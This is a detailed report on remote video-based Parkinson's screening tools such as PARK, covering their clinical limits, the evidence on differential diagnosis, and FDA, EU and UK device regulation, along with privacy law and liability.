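A camera cannot record rigidity, because an examiner has to feel it. To test postural stability, the examiner stands behind the patient, ready to catch them, then pulls their shoulders sharply backwards and counts the steps they need to recover. *Neurological Examination via Telemedicine* advises against doing this "pull test" remotely unless a trained health professional is close to the patient. A remote doctor also cannot reliably test reflexes or measure muscle strength precisely, and may struggle to judge slow vertical eye movements on video.

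Doctors can partly work around these gaps when monitoring patients. Rigidity and postural stability account for six of the 33 scores in MDS-UPDRS Part III, and the total is invalid if more than three are missing. On the older version of the scale, however, researchers could accurately predict the full total from the remaining items.

Diagnosis is more difficult without an in-person examination. To meet the MDS criteria, a patient with bradykinesia but no rest tremor must have rigidity, which a doctor has to feel. PARK also does not film the hands at rest, so even a perfect analysis of its three tasks could establish only bradykinesia.

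Rest tremor would be easier than rigidity to add to a remote assessment. Di Biase and colleagues describe software that scored rest tremor from videos of 55 people with PD, in close agreement with clinicians (ICC 0.93).

### Estimating rigidity from other movements

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Remote scoring models of rigidity and postural stability of Parkinson’s disease*, tried to infer both missing signs, rigidity and postural stability, from movements a camera can record. They filmed 104 people with PD at a Beijing hospital doing 11 tasks, including finger tapping, toe tapping, rising from a chair and walking. Specialists examined the patients in person and scored both signs. The researchers trained their models on 89 patients and tested them on the other 15.

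Rigidity could plausibly be inferred from other movements, because stiffness affects them. In an earlier study, people with more rigid arms released keyboard keys more slowly (correlation −0.58), so release speed explained about a third of the variation in rigidity.

The table shows how well the models' scores matched the specialists'. Weighted kappa penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Sign | Weighted kappa | Confidence interval | Same score as the specialists |
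|---|---|---|---|
| Arm rigidity | 0.58 | 0.34–0.81 | 73% |
| Leg rigidity | 0.66 | 0.47–0.86 | 70% |
| Neck rigidity | 0.60 | 0.27–0.94 | 73% |
| Postural stability | 0.66 | 0.34–0.98 | 73% |

The two specialists agreed with each other much more closely (kappa 0.93). The models' agreement would still be useful if it held up in more patients, but 15 people are too few to tell. In such a small group, kappa can also swing easily by chance when the models are changed. Leaving out rising from a chair, which contributed only 3.6% to the leg model, lowered kappa from 0.66 to 0.45. Cutting the neck model from eight tasks to four raised its kappa from 0.60 to 0.67.

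A bigger problem is that everyone in the study had PD. People tend to become slower, stiffer and less steady as PD advances, so the models could have done well just by measuring overall severity. To show that a model detects rigidity itself, researchers would need to test people who are equally slow but differ in rigidity, including some without PD. For now, the method might help complete a severity score for someone already diagnosed, but it cannot provide the evidence of rigidity that a diagnosis requires. The method also needs recordings of walking and other tasks that PARK does not record. Five of the 11 researchers worked for Gyenno Science, a company in Shenzhen.

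Having a trained nurse beside the patient is a better-tested solution. In one randomised trial covered by the telemedicine review, nurses performed the pull test and described the rigidity they felt while specialists watched on video. The motor scores were reliable overall, but rigidity was one of only two items that did not reach fair agreement with in-person ratings.

### Diseases that resemble PD

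Differential diagnosis means working out which of several similar diseases a patient has. The table shows what usually distinguishes PD from four common alternatives, although individual patients often do not fit the pattern.

| Condition | History | Examination | Response to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential tremor | Shaking of both hands for years, often in relatives too | Tremor mainly when the hands are held up or in use; little or no slowness | Levodopa rarely helps |
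| Drug-induced parkinsonism | Use of an antipsychotic, metoclopramide or a similar drug | Can look just like PD, often on both sides | Usually improves after the drug is stopped, sometimes only after months |
| Multiple system atrophy (MSA) | Early fainting or bladder problems | Poor coordination; blood pressure that drops on standing | Weak or temporary response to levodopa |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP) | Early falls | Slow or limited vertical eye movements; poor balance | Weak or temporary response to levodopa |

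Very little of this appears in a recording of tapping, smiling and speech. People with drug-induced parkinsonism, MSA or PSP can all tap slowly and show less facial expression, so PARK could detect real signs of parkinsonism in them but wrongly attribute those signs to PD. Asking about medication might help identify drug-induced parkinsonism more than using a better camera would.

Even a full examination often fails to identify the disease correctly. *Machine Learning-Based Differential Diagnosis of Parkinson's Disease Using Kinematic Feature Extraction* (Matsumoto, Miah and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 134 people whose doctors had diagnosed MSA. Autopsy confirmed the diagnosis in only 83 (62%). Most of the others had dementia with Lewy bodies, PSP or PD.

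A single recording cannot show how a patient responds to levodopa, but a supervised remote visit may be able to. *Remote levodopa challenge test in Parkinson's disease* compared a motor scale modified for remote use with the standard one. Agreement on the total score was high before medication (ICC 0.89) and after (0.92), but agreement on tremor fell from 0.80 to 0.43, perhaps partly because there was less tremor left to measure.

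### Can software tell these diseases apart?

The clearest test comes from *Machine Learning in the Parkinson’s disease smartwatch (PADS) dataset* (Varghese, Brenner and colleagues, 2024). Smartwatches on both wrists recorded people with PD, people with similar disorders and healthy people during 11 short tasks. Participants also answered questions about symptoms such as poor sleep. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

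| Data used | PD or healthy? | PD or a similar disorder? |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | 79% | 69% |
| Questions | 90% | 68% |
| Both | 91% | 72% |

The same kind of data distinguished people with PD from healthy people with 91% accuracy, but from people with similar disorders with only 72%. Questions about sleep and fatigue were the most useful for recognising healthy people but added little when everyone was ill. Varghese and colleagues point out that a model trained only on PD and healthy people learns to detect abnormal movement in general, so it will misclassify conditions such as essential tremor. PARK's training was similar in this respect, so it probably has the same weakness.

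A smaller study by Cummings (2025), *Applying Wearable Sensors and Machine Learning to the Diagnostic Challenge*, used a single sensor on the lower back to compare 260 people with PD to 18 with other forms of parkinsonism. The most informative task was the Timed Up and Go test, in which a person stands from a chair, walks a short distance, turns, walks back and sits down. This task alone gave a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, within 0.2% of that of movement disorder experts.

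The second group had only 18 people, so the match with experts means little. One more mistake in that group would lower balanced accuracy by almost three percentage points. If the model had correctly identified 14 of the 18, its true success rate could plausibly be from 52% to 94%. The 18 also had several diseases, so the result does not show which diseases the sensor can recognise.

Matsumoto and colleagues used motion sensors on the thumb and index finger to try to distinguish between 14 people with PD, 16 with PSP, 13 with MSA and 11 healthy people. Their model classified two-thirds of the individual recordings correctly. Combining each person's recordings raised this to 48 of the 54 people (89%).

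The finger-tapping model could have separated the diseases partly by severity, because the patients with PSP and MSA were much more severely affected, with motor scores averaging about 45, compared with 27 in the PD group. Severity would not separate patients at a first appointment, when all these diseases may still be mild. The study also started with more than 700 measurements for 54 people, which makes it easy to find patterns that would not appear in other patients.

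Walking may provide more information than tapping. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a larger study of walking and balance that distinguished 551 people with PD from 38 with PSP with an AUROC of 0.96. However, sensitivity was only 56%, so good ranking again did not mean a good yes-or-no test.

Evidence from ordinary video is even scarcer, because most of the diagnostic studies that di Biase and colleagues reviewed compared people with PD to healthy people. PARK has no published results for people with essential tremor, MSA or PSP. Its developers could fill this gap by recording patients at a movement disorder clinic before their diagnosis.

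### What scans and protein tests add

DAT-SPECT is a brain scan that shows whether the dopamine system is damaged. Staff inject a weakly radioactive tracer that attaches to the endings of dopamine-producing nerve cells, and a scanner measures how much has collected there. The scan is usually abnormal in PD and normal in essential tremor and drug-induced parkinsonism. It is also abnormal in MSA and PSP, so it helps little in telling them from PD.

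An alpha-synuclein seed amplification assay tests for misfolded alpha-synuclein, usually in spinal fluid. The laboratory adds normal alpha-synuclein to the sample, and any misfolded protein makes the normal protein clump. A positive result points to PD or dementia with Lewy bodies and away from PSP, which involves a different protein. MSA also involves alpha-synuclein, but assay results in MSA vary.

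Islam and colleagues did not compare PARK with either test. They say they do not expect PARK to outperform the tests, and that both can be too expensive or unavailable for the people it is meant to reach. That is a good reason not to require a scan of every user, but a comparison would be valuable even if PARK performed worse. Scanning the undiagnosed people PARK flagged could have shown whether it was wrong or had found early disease.

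### Seeing a neurologist by video

A video visit with a neurologist has many of the same physical limits as an automated test, but the neurologist can respond to what they see and hear. They can ask about medication, falls and fainting, move the camera to the patient's feet, or have the patient recite the months backwards, which can bring out a hidden rest tremor. In a survey cited in the telemedicine review, neurologists rated taking a history by video as equal to or better than taking one in person.

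*Televisits for Parkinson's disease* (Canoro, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of video and telephone visits, including seven randomised trials. The largest US trial randomly assigned 195 people with Parkinson's to usual care or to usual care plus up to four video visits with a specialist over a year. Patients completed 92% of the video visits as scheduled and saved travel time, but their quality of life did not improve more than the control group's.

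*Virtual house calls for Parkinson disease (Connect.Parkinson)* set out a plan to reach people with poor access to care by recruiting in areas where many people with PD did not see a neurologist. But most of those who joined were white and college-educated, and many already had a PD specialist, so extra visits could help them less.

A 2025 trial in six countries came closer to testing whether video can replace in-person visits. It randomly assigned 209 people to see a neurologist in person every three months, or to have two of those appointments by video. Doctors changed treatment about equally often in both groups. The video group still had in-person visits at the start, after six months and after a year, so the trial supports combining video with in-person visits but does not show that patients can do without physical examinations. Canoro and colleagues report that no participants in Egypt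 or Uruguay completed the study.

The evidence on remote ratings is less reassuring than the evidence on satisfaction and attendance. In a study of 40 people with early PD, remote and in-person scores on the motor examination (MDS-UPDRS Part III) had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.43, compared with more than 0.8 for the parts of the scale that rely on patients' answers. Some of the gap between remote and in-person motor scores arose because different examiners rated the patients up to about four weeks apart, and video raters tend to give lower scores. Canoro and colleagues describe the agreement in this study as good overall, which is too generous for the motor examination.

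Another study measured patients' hand movements by video and in person only 20 minutes apart and found much closer agreement, with ICCs above 0.75. It had just 21 participants and did not take place in their homes, where conditions can be much worse. In *Feasibility for evaluating motor aspects of Parkinson's disease through video consultations*, Brazilian researchers examined 34 patients of the public health system, who used their own devices. The researchers could complete the motor rating for only 41% of the patients and could not judge walking in 29%, often because the room was too small. Incomplete examinations were more common among people with greater disability.

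Studies of diagnosis by video seem to give better results. Canoro and colleagues cite one in which neurologists confirmed 97% of PD diagnoses among 166 people they saw remotely. But these people had volunteered as PD patients, and the neurologists could ask about their history and treatment. Confirming an existing diagnosis is easier than diagnosing a patient with a new tremor. The reviewers conclude that remote visits work well for follow-up but less well for diagnosis, because the examination is incomplete.

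### When the alternative is no examination

The strongest case for a test like PARK is for people who would otherwise see nobody. For them, it matters little that a neurologist would do better. A positive result could turn a vague worry into a reason to see a doctor, and the test would take none of a specialist's time until then. A video visit provides more information but needs a specialist for every patient.

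One participant without PD in the study by Islam and colleagues called PARK "fantastic for people without access to doctors and people with mobility issues". Both groups could gain a lot from a test at home, but the benefit depends on whether users it flags can then get an examination. Those who can't will have learned that they may have the disease without getting a diagnosis or treatment.

People with poor access to doctors often have poor access to technology too. In another Brazilian study in the review by Canoro and colleagues, video visits were feasible for only 38% of 130 patients, and patients with higher incomes were more likely to be able to use them. PARK requires a computer and a user who can read English aloud, so some of the people with the least access to doctors could not use it.

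This argument supports offering a test where no examination is available, but not removing an examination that people already have, because the alternative to the test is then a doctor who can feel rigidity and take a history.

### Triage, support or replacement

Software could fit into care in three quite different ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| Use | Who makes the diagnosis | Study needed |
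|---|---|---|
| Triage: the result affects how soon someone sees a neurologist | Neurologist | People on a real waiting list, including those with similar diseases |
| Support: a general practitioner (GP) uses the result when deciding on a referral | Neurologist, after the GP's referral | GPs' decisions with and without the software |
| Replacement: the result takes the place of the visit | Software | Undiagnosed patients, followed for years, with scans or autopsies where possible |

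Triage is the use that Islam and colleagues describe most directly. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them with PD, are waiting to see a neurologist who takes five new patients a week. Without triage, the average wait is about 10 weeks. Suppose also that 40 of the others have a similar disease and 40 have no movement disorder, and that PARK flags 83% of the people with PD, half of those with a similar disease and 22% of those with no movement disorder. It would flag about 46 people, 17 of them with PD.

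If the neurologist saw those 46 first, the 17 would wait about five weeks on average instead of 10, and the three whom PARK missed would wait about 15 weeks. Most of the false alarms would be people with a similar disease, who also need a neurologist, so seeing them early would not be a waste. For triage, software that recognises who needs a neurologist may be more useful than software that recognises only PD.

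No PARK study has tested this on patients waiting for a diagnosis. A trial would have to measure how long everyone waited, including the people moved down the list.

**Using the software to support a GP** could help each catch the other's mistakes. A GP can feel for rigidity, perform a pull test and check the patient's medication, while the software measures small changes in movement that a GP may rarely see. However, a GP who suspects PD might drop a justified referral because of a low score. Researchers could test the overall effect by giving the software to randomly chosen practices and comparing their referrals and eventual diagnoses with those of other practices. GPs did not use the results in the PARK studies, so PARK's accuracy alone cannot show whether it would improve their decisions.

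CheckPD, a smartphone test, is at a similar stage. Win (2026) used data from 344 people with PD and 335 healthy people, and a neurologist confirmed the status of both groups. The tasks included tests of rest tremor, walking and balance, which PARK does not cover. The best combination of tasks had an AUROC of 0.91 in 90 people held out from training.

Win nevertheless concludes that the findings "do not establish diagnostic validity" or show that the test is ready for clinical use. They support further study of the app as a possible addition to the assessment before a specialist visit. That research would need to test the app on new groups of people and on patients with similar diseases, and find out how it fits into doctors' work.

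Replacing in-person assessment with software has the least support. The software would have to distinguish PD from the diseases that resemble it. PARK's studies did not test this, and the smartwatch models did it only moderately well. The software would also have to work without an examination for rigidity or a record of how the patient responds to levodopa. Neither the PARK study nor the CheckPD study proposes this use. Islam and colleagues call PARK "a screening, not diagnostic, tool" and say it should complement expert evaluation, not replace it.

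## Which rules govern a remote Parkinson's test, and has any been authorised?

Medical device law applies to PARK even though its developers call it a screening tool. In the United States, software that looks for signs of PD in a video is a medical device, and a company would normally need authorisation before offering it to the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised several products that track symptoms in people with PD, and one that helps specialists distinguish PD from similar diseases on brain scans. No regulator appears to have authorised a video test to screen for or diagnose PD, and PARK is still a research tool.

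### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges that intent from the maker's claims, instructions and advertising. Software that turns webcam images into a risk score for PD is therefore a medical device, although the webcam itself is not.

In 2016, Congress excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device. Two of the exclusions might seem to fit PARK, one for software that supports health professionals' decisions and the other for general wellness software. The exclusions are law, but the FDA's guidance on them, updated in January 2026, is not binding.

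Decision-support software must meet four conditions to avoid regulation as a device. The table applies the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) to PARK.

| Condition | Does PARK meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from a sensor | No, it analyses video and sound |
| It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | No, it works from raw recordings |
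| It makes recommendations to a health professional | No, it gives results to the user |
| The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software | Probably not, because nobody can interpret the speech measurements |

Analysing video is enough to rule PARK out. The FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if the person who took it had another purpose in mind, so a home video of someone smiling qualifies. The guidance's examples of devices also include software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of people coughing or reciting set sentences, which is very close to PARK's speech task.

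PARK also fails to qualify for the exclusion because it gives results directly to patients, and the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals. Sending the results to a doctor instead would solve this problem but not the first one. A program that listed possible diagnoses from a neurologist's written findings, without using a camera, could qualify if the neurologist could check how it reached them. Someone would still have to examine the patient first.

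The wellness exclusion covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product loses this status if its maker presents it as a screening tool for a disease, or if its advertising or on-screen text mentions a specific disease. Labelling a test "screening, not diagnostic" therefore does not qualify it for the exclusion, because screening and diagnosis both count as medical purposes.

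A company might avoid regulation by removing every mention of PD and selling a finger-tapping game that tracks coordination. The game could suggest seeing a health professional after an unusual result, but the message could not name a disease or call the result abnormal, so it could not tell users whether they might have PD. The exclusion would no longer apply if the company advertised the game to people worried about PD.

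### Three routes to authorisation

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. All devices must meet general requirements, such as accurate labelling, quality control and reporting of serious problems. Class II devices need more than these requirements, but the FDA can manage their risks with extra rules called special controls (FDA, 2021). Class III is for the highest-risk devices.

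**510(k) clearance** is the usual route for class II devices. The developer must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but they can use different technology as long as the differences do not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

NeuroRPM, an Apple Watch app that measures PD symptoms, is an example. Its developer compared it with the Personal KinetiGraph (PKG), an older wrist-worn monitor. NeuroRPM uses machine learning while the PKG uses equations and fixed thresholds, but the FDA accepted the difference because both measure movement symptoms in people with PD. The same comparison would fail at the first step for PARK, because looking for PD in people without a diagnosis is a different use.

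**De Novo classification** is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The developer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own special controls, and later products can use the original device as a predicate in a 510(k) application.

**Premarket approval** is the route for class III devices. The developer must prove directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The FDA could require this for a public PD test if it decided that special controls could not adequately reduce the harm from wrong results. De Novo seems more likely, because the test itself is harmless and a doctor can check a positive result before starting treatment.

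The FDA clears devices under 510(k), grants De Novo requests and approves premarket approval applications, but companies often call all three outcomes "FDA approval". A clearance shows that a product is comparable to an earlier one, so it can be based on much less evidence than an approval.

### Updating a model after authorisation

A developer may want to retrain a model as new recordings arrive, but a significant change to an authorised device can require a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed developers to include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts it, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

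For PARK, such a plan could cover retraining UFNet on more recordings of the same three tasks, with a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each new version. It could not cover adding diagnosis of multiple system atrophy to a test for PD, because that would be a new use. PARK also depends on other organisations' software, including MediaPipe for tracking hands and WavLM for speech. If Google changed how MediaPipe locates a fingertip, PARK's tapping measurements could change too, so PARK's developers would need to keep a fixed version or test every update.

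The details could change soon. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Products that monitor people with PD

Most authorised PD products are legally "tremor transducers", a category for devices that measure the severity of a tremor. Many now also measure dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that long-term levodopa treatment often causes. The table gives each product's authorised uses, with key phrases quoted from the FDA's records.

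| Product | Sensor | Authorised use | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKG | Wrist-worn monitor | "Quantify kinematics of movement disorder symptoms", including tremor, bradykinesia and dyskinesia; monitor movement during sleep | People aged 46–83 with "conditions such as Parkinson's disease" |
| Kinesia | Motion sensor worn on the hand | Measure movement symptoms such as tremor | People with movement disorders |
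| StrivePD, Parky and Sine | Apple Watch | "Quantify kinematics of movement disorder symptoms", including tremor and dyskinesia | People aged 45 or over with mild to moderate PD |
| NeuroRPM | Apple Watch | "Quantify movement disorder symptoms during wake periods", including tremor, bradykinesia and dyskinesia, in clinics and at home | People aged 46–85 with PD |
| Neu Health's tremor module | Smartphone motion sensors | "Quantify kinematics of movement disorder symptoms", including tremor | People aged 45 or over with mild to moderate PD |

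"Quantify kinematics" means measuring movement. None of these products is authorised to detect PD, and none analyses video. The PKG's wording does not explicitly require a PD diagnosis, but measuring someone's tremor is different from deciding what causes it. PKG Health's web page *Intended Use* has almost the same wording for Australia and the EU, without the age limits.

The newest clearances are also for monitoring. In August 2026, the FDA cleared a wearable system from Empatica that tracks movement, sleep and whether patients take their medication, according to Practical Neurology's *Wearable Platform Cleared for Parkinson Disease Symptom Monitoring* (2026). *FDA Clears Kneu Health Apple Watch Tool for 24/7 Parkinson's Tremor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a September clearance for an app that measures tremor and dyskinesia around the clock.

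The evidence behind these clearances can be modest. NeuroRPM's study involved 36 people with PD at a single site, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records. Three specialists rated the participants' symptoms, and the app had to detect the same ones.

| Symptom | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor | 72% (61–82%) | 95% (91–98%) |
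| Bradykinesia | 71% (59–83%) | 77% (68–86%) |
| Dyskinesia | 71% (53–87%) | 95% (91–97%) |

The developer tested NeuroRPM on people doing everyday tasks in the clinic, not in their homes, although the app is also authorised for home use. It classifies minor and mild bradykinesia as normal, so it would be poorly suited to finding early disease.

A sensitivity of 71% can be acceptable for monitoring. NeuroRPM gives a new result every 15 minutes, and a doctor looks at the pattern over many hours, so one missed episode of tremor matters little. But a screening test may give a person only one result, so a miss could delay their diagnosis.

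Neu Health's tremor module had even less evidence. According to Innolitics, the company submitted bench tests but no clinical study. The module's measurements correlated with the standard clinical scale at 0.92 for rest tremor and 0.85 for tremor while holding a posture. The published p-value for the 0.85 correlation, 0.002, is consistent with only about ten measurements.

The FDA (2026) cleared Sine in June, after its maker showed that the app correctly transmits, stores and displays the watch's measurements. The application relied on a larger study that Apple had already done to validate those measurements, which included 343 people with PD and 171 older people without a diagnosis. In the group without PD, the watch wrongly detected tremor a median of 0.25% of the time.

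That low rate does not make the watch suitable for screening, because tremor is not always present in PD and also occurs in other conditions. Sine's maker would need new evidence and a new authorisation to sell the app as a test for PD.

### The first authorised diagnostic aid

On 3 April 2026, the FDA (2026) granted a De Novo request for neuropacs, software that helps specialists distinguish PD, progressive supranuclear palsy and the form of multiple system atrophy that most resembles PD. The software analyses diffusion MRI, a type of brain scan that measures how water moves through tissue. The decision created a new category, the "Parkinsonian syndrome diagnostic aid".

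Neuropacs is authorised only for people aged 40 or over who have one of the three diseases. Doctors must first rule out other causes of parkinsonism, including drugs, strokes and dementia with Lewy bodies. The software is available only on prescription, and doctors may not base their decisions on its result alone. It therefore helps with the last step of a difficult diagnosis, whereas PARK is meant for people who may never have seen a neurologist.

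The new category is broader than the first product in it. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry describes software that analyses "patient-specific data" and does not mention MRI. A future video tool could fit that description if doctors prescribed it and used it alongside other evidence. The tool would still need the same intended use as neuropacs to claim neuropacs as its predicate. A public website that gives people a PD score without a doctor's involvement would not fit the category.

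The FDA identified two main risks from wrong results. A false positive could lead to the wrong treatment and delay the diagnosis of another disease, and a false negative could delay diagnosis or treatment of PD. It also warned that doctors might rely too much on the software. Developers of products in this category must therefore:

- test accuracy in the intended patients, under realistic conditions and against a suitable reference standard;
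- show that results are reproducible;
- describe the people whose data they used to train the model;
- name any groups for whom the software may work less well or has no validation;
- explain how to interpret results and what could happen if someone misreads them.

Neuropacs had much more clinical evidence than the tremor monitors. *UF research helps establish new FDA pathway for Parkinson's diagnostics* (Katz, 2026) describes a study that recruited 249 patients at 21 sites in the US and Canada and also used existing data from 396 others. David Vaillancourt, who led the study, co-founded the company, so an independent study would be a valuable check. But the patients had the diseases that the software must tell apart, a comparison missing from PARK's validation.

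### Video tools in China

MoDAS, from the Chinese company NERVTEX, is the authorised product closest to a video test for PD. A health worker films the patient with a phone or tablet, and the software measures the patient's movements. NERVTEX's *Record short videos to assess Parkinson's disease* (2023) calls it the first video-based AI device approved for assessing movement disorders.

Accounts of the software's purpose vary. According to China Daily's *AI tool for Parkinson's disease evaluation approved for use in China* (2023), it helps assess the motor symptoms of people with PD. BioWorld's *Nervtex's movement disorders diagnostic assessment software gets NMPA approval* describes it as processing video of people with "potential or existing movement disorders", which could include people without a diagnosis. Ang writes in *China approves AI-based movement disorder analysis software* that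 the measurements support diagnosis and treatment. None of them quotes the official registration.

All of these accounts are consistent with a tool that gives measurements to a doctor, who interprets them. MoDAS may therefore help with diagnosis, but the accounts do not show that Chinese regulators authorised it to decide by itself whether someone has PD. MoDAS is also much slower than PARK. In one demonstration, filming 16 items took about half an hour and processing them took another 40 minutes.

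The sources also disagree about who approved it. NERVTEX names China's national regulator, while China Daily refers to approval in Hubei province. The company holds class II device approvals, which provincial authorities normally issue in China, so China Daily's account is probably more precise. NERVTEX reports that the software's results agreed closely with doctors' assessments, but gives no figures that would allow a comparison with other tools.

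A second Chinese system comes closer to diagnosis but is not specific to PD. PUMCH (2023), a Beijing hospital, announced the registration of a balance test that uses depth cameras, which record how far away each point is. It is meant to help doctors diagnose and monitor diseases of the nervous system. People cannot take the test alone at home.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The EU's definition of a medical device covers diagnosis, monitoring and prediction of disease, so it includes a test that estimates someone's risk of PD. Before selling a device, developers must give it a CE mark, which declares that it meets EU requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they first need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments have authorised to assess devices.

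Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software according to the harm a wrong decision could cause.

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs such decisions where an error could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs such decisions where an error could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
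| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where changes could mean immediate danger |
| Does none of these things | I |

A PARK-like test would be at least class IIa. The developer could argue that it doesn't belong in a higher class because no treatment has been shown to slow PD. If such a treatment became available, a missed case could cause irreversible harm, and the same software might belong in class III.

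The scope of NICE's *Devices for remote continuous monitoring of people with Parkinson's disease* lists the PKG as class IIa. A monitor and a screening test can therefore share a class in the EU, but they need different evidence. The developer of a screening test would have to show that the signs it measures are linked to PD, that the software measures them reliably, and that its results are accurate in the intended users. PARK has good evidence for the link to PD, some for reliable measurement and little for accuracy in the intended users.

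### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, so a PARK-like test in class IIa or above would qualify. The developer would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records and automatic logs, explain the system's limits and make human oversight possible. The test would also have to meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

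The data requirement could be the hardest for PARK to meet. Training and test data must represent the intended users well enough and take into account where and how they will use the system. Almost all of PARK's participants lived in the United States, so a developer would probably need new recordings before selling the test in Poland or Portugal.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a PD test still needs certification before it can be sold during the delay. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would reduce the overlap between the two laws by taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that imposes these duties directly.

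### The UK

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The main regulations date from 2002 and follow older EU law. A company must register its device with the MHRA and use either the British UKCA mark or a CE mark, which Great Britain still accepts.

Under the older rules, a developer can place some diagnostic software in the lowest class and certify it without an outside assessment. A PARK-like test might therefore face a lighter check in Great Britain than in the EU, although the MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Even if the test were authorised, the NHS might not use it. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use, treats authorisation only as a starting point and then looks at benefits and costs.

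### The evidence PARK would need

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it claims the test can do. The table compares three possible claims with the research on video tests.

| Claim | Likely US route | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures symptoms in people with PD | 510(k) | Agreement with clinicians' ratings or with an authorised product | Several studies of scoring tools, one with 628 patients |
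| Helps a doctor decide whether a patient has PD | De Novo | Accuracy in undiagnosed patients, including those with similar diseases | No published PARK results |
| Tells members of the public whether they may have PD | De Novo or premarket approval | Accuracy at home in undiagnosed people, and evidence that users understand the result and respond safely | PARK's home test of 66 people, with PD cases already diagnosed |

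Monitoring would be the easiest claim to get authorised. A company could compare a video tool with the PKG, a wrist sensor, but the FDA would first have to accept that using a camera instead raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness. This route would suit tools that score severity, such as those that rate finger tapping. PARK's main output is the probability that someone has PD, which is of no use for monitoring people who already know they have it.

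A company might therefore be tempted to get a video tool cleared for monitoring and then hint in its advertising that people worried about Parkinson's should try it. The FDA could treat that as promotion of an unauthorised use, but members of the public might notice only the words "FDA cleared".

### How a research website can offer a test

Researchers can test an unauthorised device on volunteers, because authorisation requires evidence from such tests. In the US, many studies of diagnostic devices are exempt from most of the FDA's rules on device research. The exemption applies only if the test is non-invasive and does not put energy into the body, and if researchers do not use it for diagnosis unless an established method confirms the result. Ethics committees and rules on informed consent still protect the participants.

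The requirement for confirmation is easier to meet for positive results than for negative ones. Someone with a high PARK score can see a neurologist, who confirms or rejects the result, but someone with a low score may close the website and not seek confirmation.

A study that does not qualify for the exemption can still go ahead without FDA approval if an ethics committee agrees that it poses no significant risk. The researchers must then label the device as investigational. They cannot advertise it as safe or effective, or charge more than they need to cover their costs.

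The website no longer counts as research once it becomes a service. Charging users for a PD score, inviting the public to use the website outside a study or selling it to clinics for routine care would normally require authorisation. A consent form does not change this if the real purpose is to provide test results. Using a study's accuracy figure to attract customers is also promotion, although publishing the figure as a research finding is legitimate.

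PARK's public website, Parktest, has had volunteers from many countries. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a business that offers an online diagnostic service to people in the EU must use a device that meets EU requirements, even if its servers are elsewhere and the service is free. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it would not exempt a commercial version.

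### Privacy of faces and voices

PARK's videos capture users' faces and voices, and often their homes, so the recordings can identify people in ways that a list of test results cannot. The software's output adds sensitive information about users' health.

In the US, privacy protection depends partly on who runs the test. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. Lawyers at Faegre Drinker (2026) advise makers of health software to consider HIPAA if they handle information it protects. A hospital using PARK would be covered, but a company offering the test directly to the public often would not be. Federal Trade Commission rules could still require such a company to notify users of a data breach.

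State laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry. PARK measures distances and movements on the face, so a court might have to decide whether that counts as such a scan. Washington State restricts how companies collect and share consumers' health data, including data that HIPAA does not cover.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, whatever its source. A company would usually need explicit consent to analyse recordings for signs of PD, and it should ask separately for permission to train future models on them. It would also have to assess the privacy risks in advance and protect any data it sent to the US. The UK has similar rules.

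To make the recordings anonymous by HIPAA's standard method, an organisation must remove full-face images and voiceprints as well as names, which would leave little of a smile or speech recording. Researchers can share measurements from them instead, as long as the measurements cannot identify anyone.

A safer design would analyse the video on the user's computer and send only the measurements or the final score. UFNet is small enough for this, though the tracking and speech programs need more computing power. Tapping angles reveal little about who someone is, but the 1,024 numbers WavLM produces from a voice are riskier. Researchers also use WavLM to recognise speakers, so a company that deleted the recording but kept those numbers could still be storing something close to a voiceprint.

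## Who is liable when a remote test is wrong?

Suppose Anna, who is 62, notices a slight tremor in her right hand and takes a video test for PD at home. The screen shows "low risk" and, in smaller print, "This is a screening tool, not a diagnosis." She doesn't see a doctor for two years. By then her hand is slow and stiff, and a neurologist diagnoses PD.

In the United States, Anna would probably struggle to win much compensation from anyone, mainly because she would have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have left her better off. New rules in the European Union make it easier to prove that software was defective, but they do not solve that problem.

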